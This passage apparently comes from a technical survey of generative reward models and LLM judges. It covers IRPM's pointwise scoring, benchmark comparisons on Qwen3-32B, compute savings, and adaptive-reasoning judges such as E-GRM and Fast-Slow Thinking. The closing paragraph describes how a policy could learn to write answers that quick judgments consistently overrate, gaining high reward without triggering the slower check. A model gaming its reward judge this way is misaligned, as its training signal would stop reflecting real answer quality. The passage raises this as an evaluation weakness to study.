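*IRPM* (Song, Xie et al., 2026) reduces this element of luck by sampling four traces for each answer and comparing each score with the other answer's average. Suppose the chosen answer gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the rejected answer gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. The rejected answer's average is 6, so the traces that gave the chosen answer 8 and 7 earn +1 and the other two earn −1. The chosen answer's average is 6.5, so the trace that gave the rejected answer 7 earns −1 and the other three earn +1. When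 annotators expressed a strong preference, a score has to beat the average by a margin to earn +1.

Song and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, which keeps growing as the scores move apart. Training collapsed, and the model kept widening the gaps between answers it already ranked correctly. They think GRPO's normalisation made this worse. Unlike BTPO, this reward had no weight that shrinks once a pair is in the right order.

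To compare methods, Song and colleagues trained several judges from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Judge, all from Qwen3-32B | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, pointwise, with reasoning | 76.8% | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Generative, pairwise | 84.3% | 71.1% |
| IRPM, pointwise | 79.6% | 74.6% |

IRPM's average is within a point of the pairwise judge's, and both are well ahead of the Bradley-Terry model's. The first row shows that the base model contributed to this result, since Qwen3-32B could already judge at least as well as the trained Bradley-Terry model when it reasoned first.

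In policy training, IRPM needed 8 judgments for a group of 8 answers, while the Reward Reasoning Model needed 32 in the setup that Song and colleagues used. They also compared IRPM with RM-R1 and found that judging took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train as a reward model, but it saved 61 hours when the policy trained against it. At 350 seconds saved per step, policy training makes up the extra 22 hours after about 230 steps. The Bradley-Terry model was still the fastest of the three.

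The judge that needs less compute also produced good policies. A 7B Qwen2.5 policy trained with it improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with fixed answers, and did better than policies trained with the 32B Reward Reasoning Model or a scalar model from Skywork. With four scores per answer, the policy reached 56.6% and also beat the one trained with RM-R1. Beating the scalar model is weak evidence of the judge's quality, because that was the 2024 Skywork model, which picks the correct answer in only 54.7% of pairs on PPE.

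### Reasoning only when the judge is uncertain

Another way to save computation is to skip the reasoning on easy cases. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, describe E-GRM, a system that first samples several short answers in parallel. If at least 80% of them agree, it returns the common answer. Otherwise, it writes several long reasoning traces, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

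About 58% of the benchmark samples that Xue and colleagues examined needed only short answers. If all long traces take the same compute, E-GRM can therefore save at most 58% of the compute needed to reason at length about every sample, minus whatever the short answers use. Skipping the long traces doesn't seem to lower its accuracy. On RM-Bench, the versions built on instruction-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 70.1% and 76.4%, while RM-R1, which reasons about every pair, scored 70.2% and 76.1% at the same sizes.

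Wu and colleagues' *Fast-Slow Thinking* model applies the same idea with a single network, which reasons only when it isn't confident enough in its immediate verdict. Reasoning raised its average accuracy by 6.6 points, so to use less computation without losing that gain, the model has to identify the pairs where reasoning would correct a wrong verdict.

Agreement between quick judgments is an imperfect sign that a case is easy, especially with only two possible verdicts. A judge guessing at random would give the same verdict at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases. With ten samples, the chance of at least eight matching verdicts falls to 11%, but this takes twice as much compute.

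More samples don't help when the quick judgments are consistently wrong, and policy training makes such cases more common. An answer that the quick judgments consistently overrate earns a high reward and never triggers the longer check, so a policy could learn to write such answers.
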